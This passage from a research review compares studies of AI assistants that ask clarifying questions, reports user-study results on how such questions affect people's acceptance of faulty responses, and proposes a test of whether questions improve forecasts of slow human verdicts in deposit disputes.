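| System | Who answered its questions | What the main scores measured |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | Nobody; raters tried to think of answers | Whether an answer could support or reverse the rater's judgment |
| CLAIM | A language model, while creating training data | Agreement with reference decisions and questions |
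| LAVOIR | A simulator; recorded customers in one test | Choice of the correct department |
| REVOIR | Language models | Correct answers and satisfied preferences |
| The image assistant | Simulated users, then 76 people | Details recovered; similarity to a photograph |

People did take part in some of the other studies. Experts and ordinary users compared CLAIM's replies with those of other models, but did not answer its questions. For REVOIR, human annotators checked the simulated user's judgments of whether an answer was acceptable, and agreed with 72 of 89.

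In the image study, each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered questions for as long as they liked. M R and colleagues compared the trained assistant with the same model before training. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The generated images' similarity to the photograph also rose more, by 0.016 instead of 0.009 on a scale where 1 means identical. However, each question and answer tended to be longer.

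Training helped with real users as well as simulated ones, but the real users behaved differently. When the assistants were free to stop, training made them ask simulated users more questions, whereas real people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have said enough, which their simulated users did not do. The participants decided when to end the questioning, so the study doesn't show whether the assistant can stop at the right time.

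The simulated customers in the LAVOIR study sometimes gave vague answers or said "I don't know", and one test of REVOIR used an inattentive user. But none of these simulated users had a reason to mislead the system, as a landlord in a dispute might have.

Simulations also leave out how being asked questions affects people. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, along with prewritten responses from an assistant. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received three responses, two of which broke one of the stated requirements, for example by promising installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

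People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They accepted more of the faulty responses unchanged (52% against 39%) and more of the correct ones (76% against 61%), so the questions made them more accepting in general. They accepted 60% of faulty responses when the mistake concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues had made sure that every response respected people's answers, so even mistakes on a topic they had been asked about concerned other parts of the instructions.

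A deposit scheme could face the same problem. Staff who see that the system has asked about the inventory may not check whether it read the document correctly. Measuring the forecast's accuracy after a question doesn't capture this effect, which depends on what people do with the forecast.

### Do the questions improve predictions of slow verdicts?

None of the studies reviewed here measures whether asking questions improves predictions of slow human verdicts. ClarifyDelphi is closest in subject, but its test counted changes in Delphi's judgments and changes that raters could imagine, and the raters' own judgments were quick. LAVOIR is closest in method because it values a question by how much the answer improves a forecast, but its correct answers come from written rules.

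In most of these studies, the person who answers the questions also decides what counts as a good result, so a system's success at a task is weak evidence that it can predict verdicts. In a deposit dispute, the landlord answers the questions but a panel decides the case, and the panel may never see the inventory the landlord described.

A direct test would use closed disputes with complete files and recorded verdicts. The system would forecast the verdict from the complaint, ask a question, receive an answer from someone with the file, and forecast again. The answer must not reveal the verdict. The main result would be the improvement in the Brier score from the first forecast to the second, minus a penalty for asking. A comparison with randomly chosen questions would show whether the system's choice of question mattered.

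Such a test could be small if the questions are good. Asking about the inventory should lower the expected Brier score on silent complaints from 0.244 to 0.090. With the usual safeguards, about 20 verdicts would be enough to detect this drop, or 100 hours of work by Ought's estimate. Asking about a written admission lowers the score by only 0.014, which would take about 220 verdicts to detect.

Data on moral judgments could provide an easier first step. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) collected people's judgments of 60 scenarios, which describe the same few actions in different circumstances. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies how language models respond to changes in context known to reverse human judgments. Researchers could hide the circumstances from a predictor, let it ask about them, and compare its forecasts with people's judgments. People probably made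 those judgments quickly, so researchers would still need to confirm a good result on verdicts that took hours of research.
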